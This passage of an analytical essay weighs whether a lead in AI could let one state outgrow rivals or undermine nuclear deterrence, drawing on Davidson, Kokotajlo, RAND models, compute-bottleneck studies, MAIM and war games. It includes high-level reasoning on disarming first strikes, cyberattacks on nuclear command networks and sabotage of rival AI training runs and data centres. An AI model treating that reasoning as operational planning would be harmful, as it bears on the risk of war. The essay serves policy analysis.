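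Davidson takes the spread of technology more seriously as an objection. China and Japan grew faster than the United States for decades by adopting technology that others had invented. Companies in the leading country would also want to sell their technology abroad. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies could earn a great deal by, for example, telling German workers how to build better robots, which would then be in Germany. A government that wanted its country to outgrow the rest of the world would have to forbid many such sales, even though they would make the country richer.

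Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. The most likely candidate is an American-led bloc that extends today's chip export controls against authoritarian countries. Members of such a bloc might worry about the precedent, because if 51 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold the bloc together.

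His other argument is about resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that used a temporary lead to take control of the solar system's resources could make its dominance permanent. It is less clear whether competing for those resources would make a country dominant in the first place. If countries took resources in proportion to their economies, one with 60% of world output would get 60% of the solar system. It would get nearly everything only if the contest were winner-takes-all, which its rivals would have strong reasons to prevent.

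Whether a small lead grows depends heavily on how fast machines can build more machines. Davidson considers a company that owns $1 trillion of physical capital and doubles it every month. After nine months it would have $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world. But Davidson estimated that just after AGI the doubling time would be about a year, which would give the company only $1.7 trillion after nine months. Davidson later added that a faster rate had become more plausible, because an intelligence explosion might come before the industrial growth.

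### Copying at human speed

Kokotajlo objected that Davidson overestimates how much copying would help a rival keep up. People leak secrets, spy and take products apart at human speed. If AI made the leader's progress 100 times faster, a rival's engineers would still need months to work out how a new product was made, and by then it would be obsolete. Leaks would also become rarer, because few humans in the leading project would still know anything worth leaking.

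Davidson replied that the rival would have AI too, and that AI should speed up copying a finished product at least as much as inventing it. Kokotajlo had been assuming a rival with nothing comparable to the leader's AI, whereas Davidson had in mind one that was only somewhat behind. Davidson then granted that in a very fast intelligence explosion, a six-month lead might amount to a millionfold advantage in effective compute, and that copying might be too slow to close the gap.

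Kokotajlo imagined Israel six months ahead in an intelligence explosion with 5% of the world's compute, against a United States with more than ten times as much. He withdrew the example partway through, conceding that he thought the United States would catch up fairly quickly with that much compute. He then supposed that the United States would need six more months to reach superintelligence, and in that case he expected Israel to pull away.

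They still disagree about how much industrial growth will remain when followers catch up in AI. If AI progress levels off and robots then take years to multiply, followers can get equally good AI before most of the industrial growth happens. Kokotajlo expects AI progress and industrial growth to overlap, so that the leader already has more than half of the productive capacity that matters by the time rivals have comparable AI.

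### A lead that shrinks as the world speeds up

In a 2019 argument that AI Impacts republished, Kokotajlo thought that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. If AI makes history run 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, the equivalent lead is between three years and about four months.

One of Kokotajlo's examples was Germany in 1939, which he gave roughly a 90% chance of beating the entire world of 1910. A commenter replied that the industries of 1910 could not have supplied enough oil and steel to keep Germany's tanks running. Kokotajlo thought that Germany could have conquered western Europe first and used the industry there.

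He also had to explain how one project could get so far ahead without inventing more than everyone else combined. In his simple model, each project can use every public idea as well as its own secret ones. The project with the most secrets therefore has the most ideas to work with and invents fastest. Investors or a government might fund it for several years, so that it would not have to sell anything that rivals could copy.

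In his scenario, the leader's advantage falls from a year to six months, and he equated those six months with 15 to 150 years in the Industrial Revolution. But at 10 to 100 times the speed of the Industrial Revolution, six months equals only five to 50 years, and much of that range is below the 30 years he thought necessary.

Kokotajlo later found that he had made a more important mistake by treating a stock of secret ideas as if it were always worth the same amount of time. If the leader's secrets amount to a year of progress at today's pace, rivals can cover the same ground in about five weeks once everyone is inventing ten times faster. To keep a one-year lead, the leader would then need ten times as many secrets. Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car is still three seconds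 behind. The gap in seconds shrinks if most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars, as public ideas help every project.

Part of the argument still holds after the correction. If the lead needed for domination also shrinks as progress speeds up, as Kokotajlo had assumed, the two effects cancel. A leader whose secrets were worth one year at the old pace still has a thirtieth of the lead it needs. It becomes dominant only if it accumulates secrets faster than its rivals discover them. Kokotajlo still thought that a single company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be far enough ahead. That is a much larger advantage than being first among several similar laboratories.

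### RAND's model

Sytsma turned these arguments into equations. A *decisive economic advantage*, in this RAND model, is a form of competition in which a lead feeds on itself, so that the follower cannot restore the balance in any useful length of time. Three gaps between the leader and the follower drive the result:

- the technology gap, Δx, is how much more a given amount of human or AI labour produces in the leader's economy
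- the deployment gap, Δz, is how much more widely the leader uses AI
- the hardware gap, Δh, is how much more chips, data centres and power the leader has for running AI.

Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so zero means parity and 0.69 means a twofold advantage. The leader gets a temporary head start. After that, if chips are plentiful, the gaps change at these rates:

dΔx/dt = λxΔx + βΔz

dΔz/dt = ρΔx + λzΔz

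λx describes how the technology gap changes by itself. It is negative if followers tend to catch up by imitation, and a value of −0.15 would halve the gap in 4.6 years. A positive λx means that better AI speeds up the leader's own AI progress, which is how Sytsma represents an intelligence explosion. λz describes how the deployment gap changes by itself. The other two numbers link the gaps. β is the degree to which wider use improves the technology, for example by producing data, and ρ is the degree to which better technology increases use.

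If λx and λz are both negative, the lead still grows when

βρ > λxλz

The left side is the strength of the loop in which use improves technology and better technology increases use. The right side is the combined strength of the two tendencies to catch up.

A shortage of chips changes the loop, because a country cannot deploy more AI than its hardware can run. The hardware gap then takes the place of the deployment gap. It shrinks by itself at a rate set by λh, but it grows as the richer leader invests part of its extra income in hardware, at a rate μ. If capital adjusts quickly, the lead grows when

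βμ > λx(λh + μ)

In Sytsma's illustrative "stable gap" case, λx, λz and λh are all −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05.

| Chips | Strength of the loop | Strength of catching up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 | The lead grows |
| Scarce | 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 | 0.15 × (0.15 − 0.05) = 0.015 | The lead shrinks |

In this case, only a shortage of chips keeps the lead from growing. The gaps close very slowly, eventually halving about every 32 years, so they look almost constant over Sytsma's 20-year period. A modest increase in investment could make the lead grow again. Raising μ from 0.05 to 0.065 would be enough, which in Sytsma's calibration roughly means mobilising 6.5% of GDP for AI hardware instead of 5%.

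### Four thousand simulated contests

Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma drew 4,000 sets at random from wide ranges and simulated 20 years with each. The table shows the results for the shortest and longest head starts.

| Head start | Capital adjusts | Lead shrinks | Lead grows, income gap under 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | quickly | 20% | 34% | 46% |
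| 3 months | slowly | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 24 months | quickly | 22% | 16% | 62% |
| 24 months | slowly | 20% | 21% | 58% |

A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the lead shrank. This result comes from the equations more than from anything about AI, because doubling all the initial gaps doubles all the later ones but cannot turn a shrinking lead into a growing one.

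The leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to go from parity to a hundredfold gap in 20 years. Of the runs that reached this gap, 96% included an intelligence explosion (a positive λx), and nearly all the others depended on reinvestment in hardware. According to Sytsma's summary, the median time to a hundredfold gap was about ten years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 without. A lead could also grow very slowly. In runs where the gap stayed under a hundredfold, the leader's income was on average only 30% higher than the follower's after 20 years.

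The percentages are shares of parameter draws and depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they don't show that a lead has an 80% chance of growing. The range for λx runs from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62% of the draws already assume that the technology gap reinforces itself. Given the other ranges, all of those draws produce a growing lead. In the remaining draws, the lead shrank a little more than half the time, and only about 5% reached a hundredfold gap. The upper limit of 0.50 rests partly on the assumption that a quarter of the leader's faster software progress would remain out of its rival's reach, a figure Sytsma presents as a simplification.

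Sytsma also tested policies that the follower adopts once the leader's income reaches five times its own. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's chips and slows its construction of data centres. "Ecosystem containment" limits where the leader can deploy its AI. The table gives the share of hundredfold gaps that each policy prevented within the 20 years.

| Policy | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
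|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3% | 30% |
| Denial, medium | 6% | 68% |
| Denial, strong | 12% | 93% |
| Containment, strong | 1% | 19% |

Acting earlier helped against an intelligence explosion, but even strong, early denial prevented only about a quarter of those cases. The figures without an explosion come from about 80 runs, so they are less exact than they look. Denial also requires the follower to control something the leader needs. A larger power that makes most of the world's machinery might, but a poorer follower probably would not.

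### Starting with the leader short of chips

In Sytsma's simulations, the leader's initial advantages in technology, deployment and hardware are never negative, so none of the runs has a more advanced power facing one with more hardware. The same equations can describe that contest. Suppose chips limit deployment on both sides and the power with more hardware has three times as many, so the advanced power's Δh is −1.1. If the gaps grow, the starting position determines which power pulls away.

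Sytsma's illustrative values for an intelligence explosion include λx = 0.1, β = 0.1, λh = −0.1 and μ = 0.15. With these values, the equations imply that the advanced power pulls away if 1.5Δx + Δh is positive. If it has a third of its rival's chips, it therefore needs technology about 2.1 times as good.

In Sytsma's "development flywheel", the technology gap closes by itself (λx = −0.2) but wide use improves technology strongly (β = 0.9), with λh at −0.2 and μ at 0.1. With these values, the advanced power's technology would instead have to be about 49 times as good. Neither set of values is an estimate, so the exact ratios mean little. The results differ so much because, when technology improves mainly through use, the power that can run more AI soon has the better technology as well.

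### Would a shortage of compute stop an intelligence explosion?

Better software can speed up AI research almost immediately, whereas chip factories and data centres take years to build. Whether a small lead grows therefore depends heavily on whether AI systems could keep accelerating research with a fairly fixed stock of chips, which they need both to run and to carry out experiments.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out an economic argument that a shortage of chips would stop them. Economists often combine two inputs, here compute K and research labour L, in a formula such as

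speed of progress = (½K^−0.2 + ½L^−0.2)^−5

where K and L both equal 1 today. As L grows without limit, its term disappears and the speed approaches 2⁵, or 32 times today's. With an exponent of −0.2, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would thus speed up software progress only about 30-fold. Nobody has a good estimate of the exponent for AI research.

Even if AI could speed up progress by at most 30 times, the advantage could be large. An advanced power that worked at that speed for a year before its rival did would make 30 years of progress at today's pace, as many years as Kokotajlo thought decisive in the industrial era. However, that progress would be in AI software, not in weapons.

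In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu estimate how far labour can replace compute in AI research. In their main model, the two are strong substitutes, so more AI researchers could make up for a lack of chips. In an alternative model, where useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models, the estimated substitutability falls almost to zero, and research cannot speed up much without more compute. They warn that their data on research compute and wages are limited.

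The alternative model would favor the larger power. If research speed were proportional to compute alone, a power with three times as many chips as its rival would progress three times as fast and erase the rival's one-year lead in six months. Diminishing returns would slow the catching up, but the more advanced power could not stay ahead by running cleverer AI researchers on the same chips.

Some historical evidence supports this. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a literature review and small tests, which found that the largest past advances in algorithms needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that many improvements are worth more at larger scales is consistent with this. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also notes that some earlier analyses underestimated how fast software was improving,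 and that correcting this makes an explosion more likely. It describes the net effect as unclear, partly because automated researchers might find ways around the shortage of compute.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers from universities and several leading AI companies, treats such an explosion as a serious possibility. It reports estimates of *r*, roughly the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort doubles. If AI does all the research, progress accelerates when *r* is above 1, and the central estimates for three areas of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. Chan and colleagues think a state could use this to turn a modest military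 lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. But they call the evidence on whether compute would limit progress mixed. Results from small experiments may not carry over to very large models, though better methods of extrapolation might fix that. Training runs that take three months or more could also slow progress.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) roughly calculate that the explosion had not begun by September 2026. They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one scale. For progress to keep accelerating without more chips or people, each extra point on the index has to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents arrived. The index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a 9% gain per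 point would multiply research productivity by 3.3 in a year, short of the 7.1 required. The 9% estimate relies on how much faster engineers are reported to work with AI, and Cunningham and colleagues find signs that the gain per point has been increasing.

Getting more AI research out of each chip may not be enough to sustain an intelligence explosion. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes this kind of progress from AI taking over tasks that only humans could do before. In its model, tasks complement one another, so the ones that still need people hold back the rest, and neither kind of progress can sustain an explosion alone. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, so it does not show whether chips would be the limit.

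An Epoch AI article, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, attributes the experts' disagreement mainly to a lack of strong evidence. Even an explosion in AI research might help an army less than it helps an AI laboratory. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI systems could become much better at improving AI without improving as much at other work. The leading power might then have far more efficient models but still need years to design a better aircraft.

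## Whether either advantage could overcome nuclear retaliation

Great wealth has given the United States little power over rivals with nuclear weapons. Its economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and together with South Korea's it is about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's. Yet neither Russia nor North Korea gives way on matters it considers vital. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote *The end of mutual assured destruction?* (2025) for Foreign Affairs, explained why in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Once both sides have nuclear weapons, the outcome of a crisis depends less on which side is stronger than on which side cares more and will run a greater risk. Even if an AI boom made one side's economy ten times larger, that would not change as long as the other side could still destroy its cities.

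To escape this limit, an attacker would have to remove its rival's second-strike capability. It could destroy the rival's weapons before launch, stop orders from reaching the launch crews, or shoot down the missiles in flight. AI might help with all three.

### How many warheads have to survive

A nuclear attacker that fails to stop one enemy weapon in twenty may lose several cities, whereas an air force can lose a third of its aircraft and still win a battle. Suppose a country has 100 warheads, and the attacker destroys most of them on the ground and stops most of the rest with missile defences. The results below assume that each warhead has the same independent chance of getting through.

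| Destroyed before launch | Survivors stopped by defences | Warheads that arrive, on average | Chance that at least one arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | none | 5 | 99% |
| 95% | 80% | 1 | 63% |
| 95% | 90% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 99% | none | 1 | 63% |
| 99% | 80% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 | 10% |

An attacker whose defences stop 90% of incoming warheads would have to destroy 99.9% of the defender's warheads first to bring the chance of any hit below 1%. The defender can also build more warheads. If it has 1,000 instead of 100, one gets through on average even after the attack in the last row. A larger power can more easily afford those extra warheads, so its resources help protect it from attack even if its technology is worse.

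Real warheads do not survive independently, because one submarine can carry as many as 200 and they are all lost if it sinks. Suppose the 100 warheads are split evenly among five submarines, and the attacker has a 95% chance of sinking each submarine. On average five warheads still survive, but the attacker now has a 77% chance of destroying all 100, compared with less than 1% if each warhead's survival were independent. If even one submarine escapes, at least 20 warheads survive.

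Strategists disagree about whether an attack must destroy every enemy nuclear weapon to be useful. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), even a low probability that one weapon survives and reaches its target could deter an attack. Most academics take a similar view. American policy has long favoured *damage limitation*, which treats losing two cities as very different from losing 20. An AI system that raised the share of weapons destroyed from 80% to 95% would be almost useless on the first view, but on the second it could make American threats more credible in a crisis, even if nobody ever launched the attack. Winter-Levy says that how much damage a country would accept is a political question that cannot be settled by technology.

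This dispute predates current AI. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that more accurate weapons and better surveillance were making *counterforce* attacks, which target an enemy's nuclear forces instead of its cities, more feasible. They expected robotics and AI to help by tracking those forces in real time. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* accepts that such tracking could in principle weaken deterrence, but only if the information is reliable, covers the whole arsenal and arrives in time to act on.

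### Finding submarines

Nuclear weapons are hardest to find on submarines, which can stay submerged for months in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, so navies mostly listen for submarines, but modern ones are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other.

AI could look for submarines by combining faint clues that mean little separately. Sonar might pick up a sound, a magnetic sensor might detect the disturbance from a steel hull, and a radar satellite might spot a slight wake on the surface. Underwater drones could then check the most likely detections.

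Suppose an attacker divides the ocean into a million patches, ten of which contain a submarine. Its detector finds 95% of submarines and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of empty patches, so it produces nine or ten real detections and about 1,000 false ones. If the attacker adds a second, independent type of sensor with the same error rates and counts only patches where both give an alarm, the false alarms fall to about one. But it then finds only about nine of the ten submarines, and the missiles on the remaining one could destroy a country.

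Finding submarines takes both good sensors and many of them. More sensors can make up for worse ones only if their errors are independent, and a decoy that plays a recording of a submarine could fool all the acoustic sensors nearby. Watching even part of the ocean would also take an enormous number of underwater drones, according to Winter-Levy, and most have short endurance and trouble communicating without giving themselves away. Some would have to operate near the rival's coast, where its navy could destroy them.

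Submarines have been vulnerable before. Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green found that the American navy was better at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s than people generally think. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the Atlantic. The Americans never got close to being able to sink every Soviet submarine at once, but the Soviet Union was slow to adapt, which shows that a country can neglect this kind of vulnerability for years.

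In a recent paper, Tom Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain a reliable means of retaliation for at least 20 years. But that depends on how fast sensors improve. If AI could do 20 years of sensor research in two, submarines might stop being reliable much sooner, although the attacker would still have to build and deploy the sensors.

### Finding mobile missiles

Russia and China also put nuclear missiles on large trucks, which hide in tunnels, under bridges or beneath netting and move in short bursts. In most unclassified models of an attack on these trucks, the attacker finds a truck's rough location and then covers the area with nuclear warheads. The number of warheads it needs depends on how far the truck could have moved.

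Suppose a truck can drive at 60 kilometres an hour in any direction, and one warhead destroys any truck within three kilometres. If the warhead arrives 30 minutes after the last sighting, the truck could be anywhere within 30 kilometres, and covering that circle takes roughly (30 / 3)² = 100 warheads. If the delay is five minutes, it takes about three. The real numbers would be lower because trucks mostly keep to roads, but fast processing matters so much because the number of warheads needed rises with the square of the delay. The same relationship helps the defender, since trucks that drive twice as fast have four times the area to hide in.

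Finding truck-mounted missile launchers depends more on the quality of the AI than finding submarines does. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and public photographs of Chinese launchers on parade could help train software to recognise them. A better model could make the launchers easier to find without more satellites. But striking them quickly enough would require weapons based nearby, since a land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China.

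The defender has cheap responses. Thomas MacDonald, in another paper recommended in the 80,000 Hours interview, lists netting over roads, decoy trucks and, in a crisis, attacks on the satellites. If there are four convincing decoys for every launcher, the attacker needs five times as many warheads. These measures don't require AI as good as the attacker's, so the larger power could use steel, fuel and netting to protect its launchers even if its models were a year behind.

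### Stopping the order to retaliate

An attacker might try to prevent anyone from ordering a nuclear strike instead of destroying the weapons themselves. The American network for nuclear command, control and communications has more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. AI could help an attacker track mobile command posts, but it would not help much against bunkers 700 metres underground, because they could survive a direct nuclear hit even if the attacker knew where they were.

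Cyberattack is the most plausible way to use AI to prevent nuclear retaliation, and the hardest to assess. Its success depends mainly on how capable the AI agents are, not how many there are, since an attacker gains little from thousands of agents that cannot get in and might be detected trying. Nuclear networks have people watching for intruders, unlike the simulated company network that OpenAI's recent models broke into. These networks are probably among the best defended anywhere, and some parts do not use digital technology at all. An intruder who waits inside one for months also risks being discovered, and the owner could interpret the intrusion as the start of a nuclear attack.

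Even a successful cyberattack might only delay retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may order a nuclear response if the commander concludes that Britain has been destroyed. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system designed to trigger retaliation if the national leadership appeared to be gone. Winter-Levy thinks hacking would be most useful against such arrangements as a way to gain time to find and destroy the weapons.

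### Shooting down the missiles

Missile defence depends more on quantity. The defence has less than half an hour to detect a launch, track objects travelling at 20 times the speed of sound and hit them. American defences could probably stop a single intercontinental missile, but not hundreds. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is discussing a system that might cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and could perhaps stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

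In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner suggests that robot factories could make thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. By a simple calculation, that would be more than enough. If each interceptor has an independent 50% chance of success, ten interceptors per warhead let through only one warhead in 1,024. If every warhead comes with 20 identical-looking decoys, the defence needs 210 interceptors per warhead for the same result, still far fewer than thousands.

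The calculation fails if the interceptors miss for the same reason. If 5% of the warheads arrive by a route that the defence does not cover, five out of 100 will get through, however many interceptors there are. AI could help by telling warheads from decoys, but rivals can hide their decoys' properties or mislead the software during missile tests. They can also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a reported range of thousands of miles, and a state could smuggle a bomb into a port.

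The two imagined powers would threaten each other's deterrent in different ways. The advanced power would have a better chance of finding hidden weapons, while the larger power would have a better chance of building enough interceptors. The larger power's effort would be much easier to notice.

### Better hiding against better finding

Aschenbrenner expects that an attack to disarm a nuclear rival would use better sensors to find even the quietest submarines, and millions or billions of mouse-sized drones to slip into the rival's territory, locate its weapons and sabotage them. Superintelligence might also discover a new method, such as deactivating nuclear weapons from a distance. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) also warns that a large AI lead could make a disarming attack possible, and that such an attack could start and end a war within hours.

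Aschenbrenner gives no numbers for the drones' range, endurance or chance of detection. The drones would be more useful against trucks in a forest than against submarines in the Pacific. The possibility of a new kind of weapon is harder to dismiss, since physicists in 1930 could not have described the atomic bomb. But that possibility is also hard to plan around, because it is no reason to think the discovery would come within a one-year lead.

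The RAND study by Burdette and colleagues argues that AI will also help the side trying to hide its forces. ScienceBlog's account describes what the study calls "fog of war machines", which would direct swarms of decoys, generate false radio traffic and move real forces when no satellite was overhead. They might also deliberately reveal some real forces to add to the confusion. The attacker would then need AI to see through these deceptions.

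RAND supports this with a result from computer science. Combining data from many sensors into one picture is *NP-hard*, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. But programs often find good answers to NP-hard problems in practice, so this result offers less protection than it seems to. RAND's stronger point is that even a superintelligent system can't analyse information it does not have. If a real launcher and a decoy look identical to every available sensor, the system can't tell them apart.

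Edward Geist of RAND has argued for deception for years. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* presents him as more cautious than those who expect AI to make disarming attacks possible. In 2019, War on the Rocks' *Military Deception* argued that AI could help hiders as much as finders, or more. The evidence does not establish that hiders will generally win, but a few surviving weapons are enough for nuclear retaliation, so the finder has to locate nearly all of them to prevent it.

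A country's ability to protect its nuclear forces depends largely on whether it knows they have become easier to find. Winter-Levy compares the speed at which AI produces a military advantage with the speed at which rivals adapt. Rivals have time to respond when a country fills the ocean with sensors, but they may see no sign that it is running better software on data it already has. Even a short technological lead could therefore be dangerous, because the rival would not know when to move its launchers or build more decoys.

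The attacker would also have trouble knowing that its system worked. It would need about 300 tests without a failure to be 95% confident that a method fails less than 1% of the time. A navy can practise against its own submarines, but it cannot count the enemy submarines it has never detected or rehearse destroying them all at once. An American president would have to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons relying on an AI system that nobody had tested in real conditions. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union during its nuclear monopoly, even though it could be sure of facing no atomic retaliation.

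But AI could make nuclear war more likely even if it never made a successful first strike possible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that deterrence could be undermined if a government believed, even mistakenly, that an enemy could find its nuclear weapons. That government might prepare to launch on less warning or let junior officers decide when to fire. Both measures would protect its ability to retaliate but make an accidental war more likely.

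### Attacking before the lead is complete

A power that expects to lose its deterrent may attack while it still has one. Such *preventive action* has been considered before. Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the same fear could deter countries from seeking dominance through AI. It calls this arrangement *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM. Rivals would watch each other's AI projects and disable any that threatened to give one state control over the rest. They might start by spying and then secretly corrupt a training run. If that failed, they could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply over the internet, and eventually bomb the data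 centre. The paper argues that such sabotage is easy enough that this deterrence already exists.

A successful attack might not delay a project for long. If better methods double effective compute every six months, a power that loses half its chips would regain its earlier effective compute in six months without replacing any. If it loses 90%, recovery would take about 20 months. This assumes that research continues at the same pace with fewer chips, so the real delay could be longer. Copies of existing models at other sites would survive. The larger power, with three times as many chips as its rival, would still have more after losing half.

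Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a state could protect its chips by putting them underground. They estimate that construction would take three to five times as long as it would above ground and cost several hundred billion dollars. A rival could sabotage the site before it was finished, and hackers or disloyal employees could still compromise it afterwards. These are reasonable objections to burying one huge data centre, but they apply less well to many smaller ones. Smaller centres could share the work, although communication between them would slow some kinds of training. This again favours the power with more resources, because it can afford more sites.

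Sabotage works as a deterrent only if the saboteur can tell when to act. Hendrycks and colleagues think that spying on most AI companies takes little more than a hidden flaw in a phone or messaging program. But researchers' messages may not reveal how close they are to a decisive system, since the researchers may not know themselves. A rival could wait for certainty and act too late, or act on suspicion and start a war over an ordinary product. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that uncertainty could make preventive action seem urgent to leaders, but could also discourage them from taking large risks against a danger they cannot measure.

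The threat of sabotage must also be known in advance to deter a rival. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage the other to be common knowledge. But if a state reveals how it would break into a rival's computers, the rival can fix the weakness. A state can threaten to bomb a data centre without revealing much, but a nuclear-armed rival might retaliate. Nuclear deterrence, if it still works, therefore helps protect data centres as well as cities.

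The alternatives rely less on attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Under RAND's "AGI Rideout" strategy, a country would make AI infrastructure harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, so that it could survive being temporarily behind.

### The Manhattan Trap

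American advocates of racing to build superintelligence believe it would be militarily decisive. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that this belief undermines their case, because if China shares it, China has a strong reason to attack the American project before it succeeds. China could limit the attack to hacking or conventional weapons, hoping that the United States would not start a nuclear war over a few data centres.

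Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of such a war. The rival might not understand what is at stake, but then there would be no one to race against. The United States might keep its progress secret, which would be hard for a project that needs so much electricity, equipment and staff. Or the rival might think it has a good chance of winning, which requires a close race that leaves no time for safety.

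They model the choice as a *trust dilemma*, in which each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained but prefers to race if the other races. Read in the order that fits this description, their example gives each side 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Suppose one side thinks the other will hold back with probability p. Holding back is then the better choice if

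10p > 2p + (1 − p)

or p > 1/9. A state would hold back even if it thought its rival was probably racing.

That result comes mostly from the payoffs. If racing alone were worth 9 points instead of 2, a state would hold back only if it thought the other more likely than not to do the same. If it were worth more than 10, the state would race whatever the other did, which is the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing have in mind. The disagreement is therefore about what a lone racer would get. A small chance of being attacked or losing control of the system lowers that value, and a good chance of lasting domination raises it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether a lone racer could achieve such domination, because a decisive advantage might require being many steps ahead, and a rival only one step behind may be able to defend itself.

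Katzke and Futerman's reasoning also assumes that governments believe in superintelligence strongly enough to risk war over it. A government that expects AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, has much less reason to attack and less reason to race.

### War games

Nobody has faced such a crisis, so researchers ask people to act one out. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on six runs of a RAND exercise called Two Moonshots. Participants advised the American president, and someone playing the national security adviser guided the discussion. They first learned from intelligence reports that China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second round, a leading American company claimed to have crossed a threshold it considered AGI and asked the government for help.

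The participants had to decide whether either claim was credible, and they wanted the government to be able to judge this quickly. This is a problem for deterrence by sabotage, because American players were unsure what a company had built even when it was asking for American help. Their advice depended heavily on what they already believed. Those who thought the first to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures, while those who worried more about AI's dangers were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

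Katzke and Futerman cite a different war game, in which the players who had fallen behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. International agreements also emerged repeatedly, though later events often strained them. The conflicts support the concern about preventive war, but the players knew they were in a race to build AI that could transform the world, while a real government might still be arguing about whether there was a race.

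A few runs of an exercise can't give a useful probability of war. If a crisis had a 39% chance of leading to war, six independent runs would all end peacefully about one time in 20. The participants are also not the leaders who would decide, and they don't face the consequences of a mistake. Two Moonshots put participants only on the American side, so it could not show whether China would sabotage the company's project. Girven describes the purpose of RAND's exercises as preparedness, not prediction.

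Games are better at showing which beliefs change people's decisions. Organisers could give two sets of groups the same crisis, tell one set that the rival was three months ahead and the other three years, and compare how often each recommended an attack. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* has already run hundreds of simulations, which would be enough for such comparisons if the simulations varied one assumption at a time.
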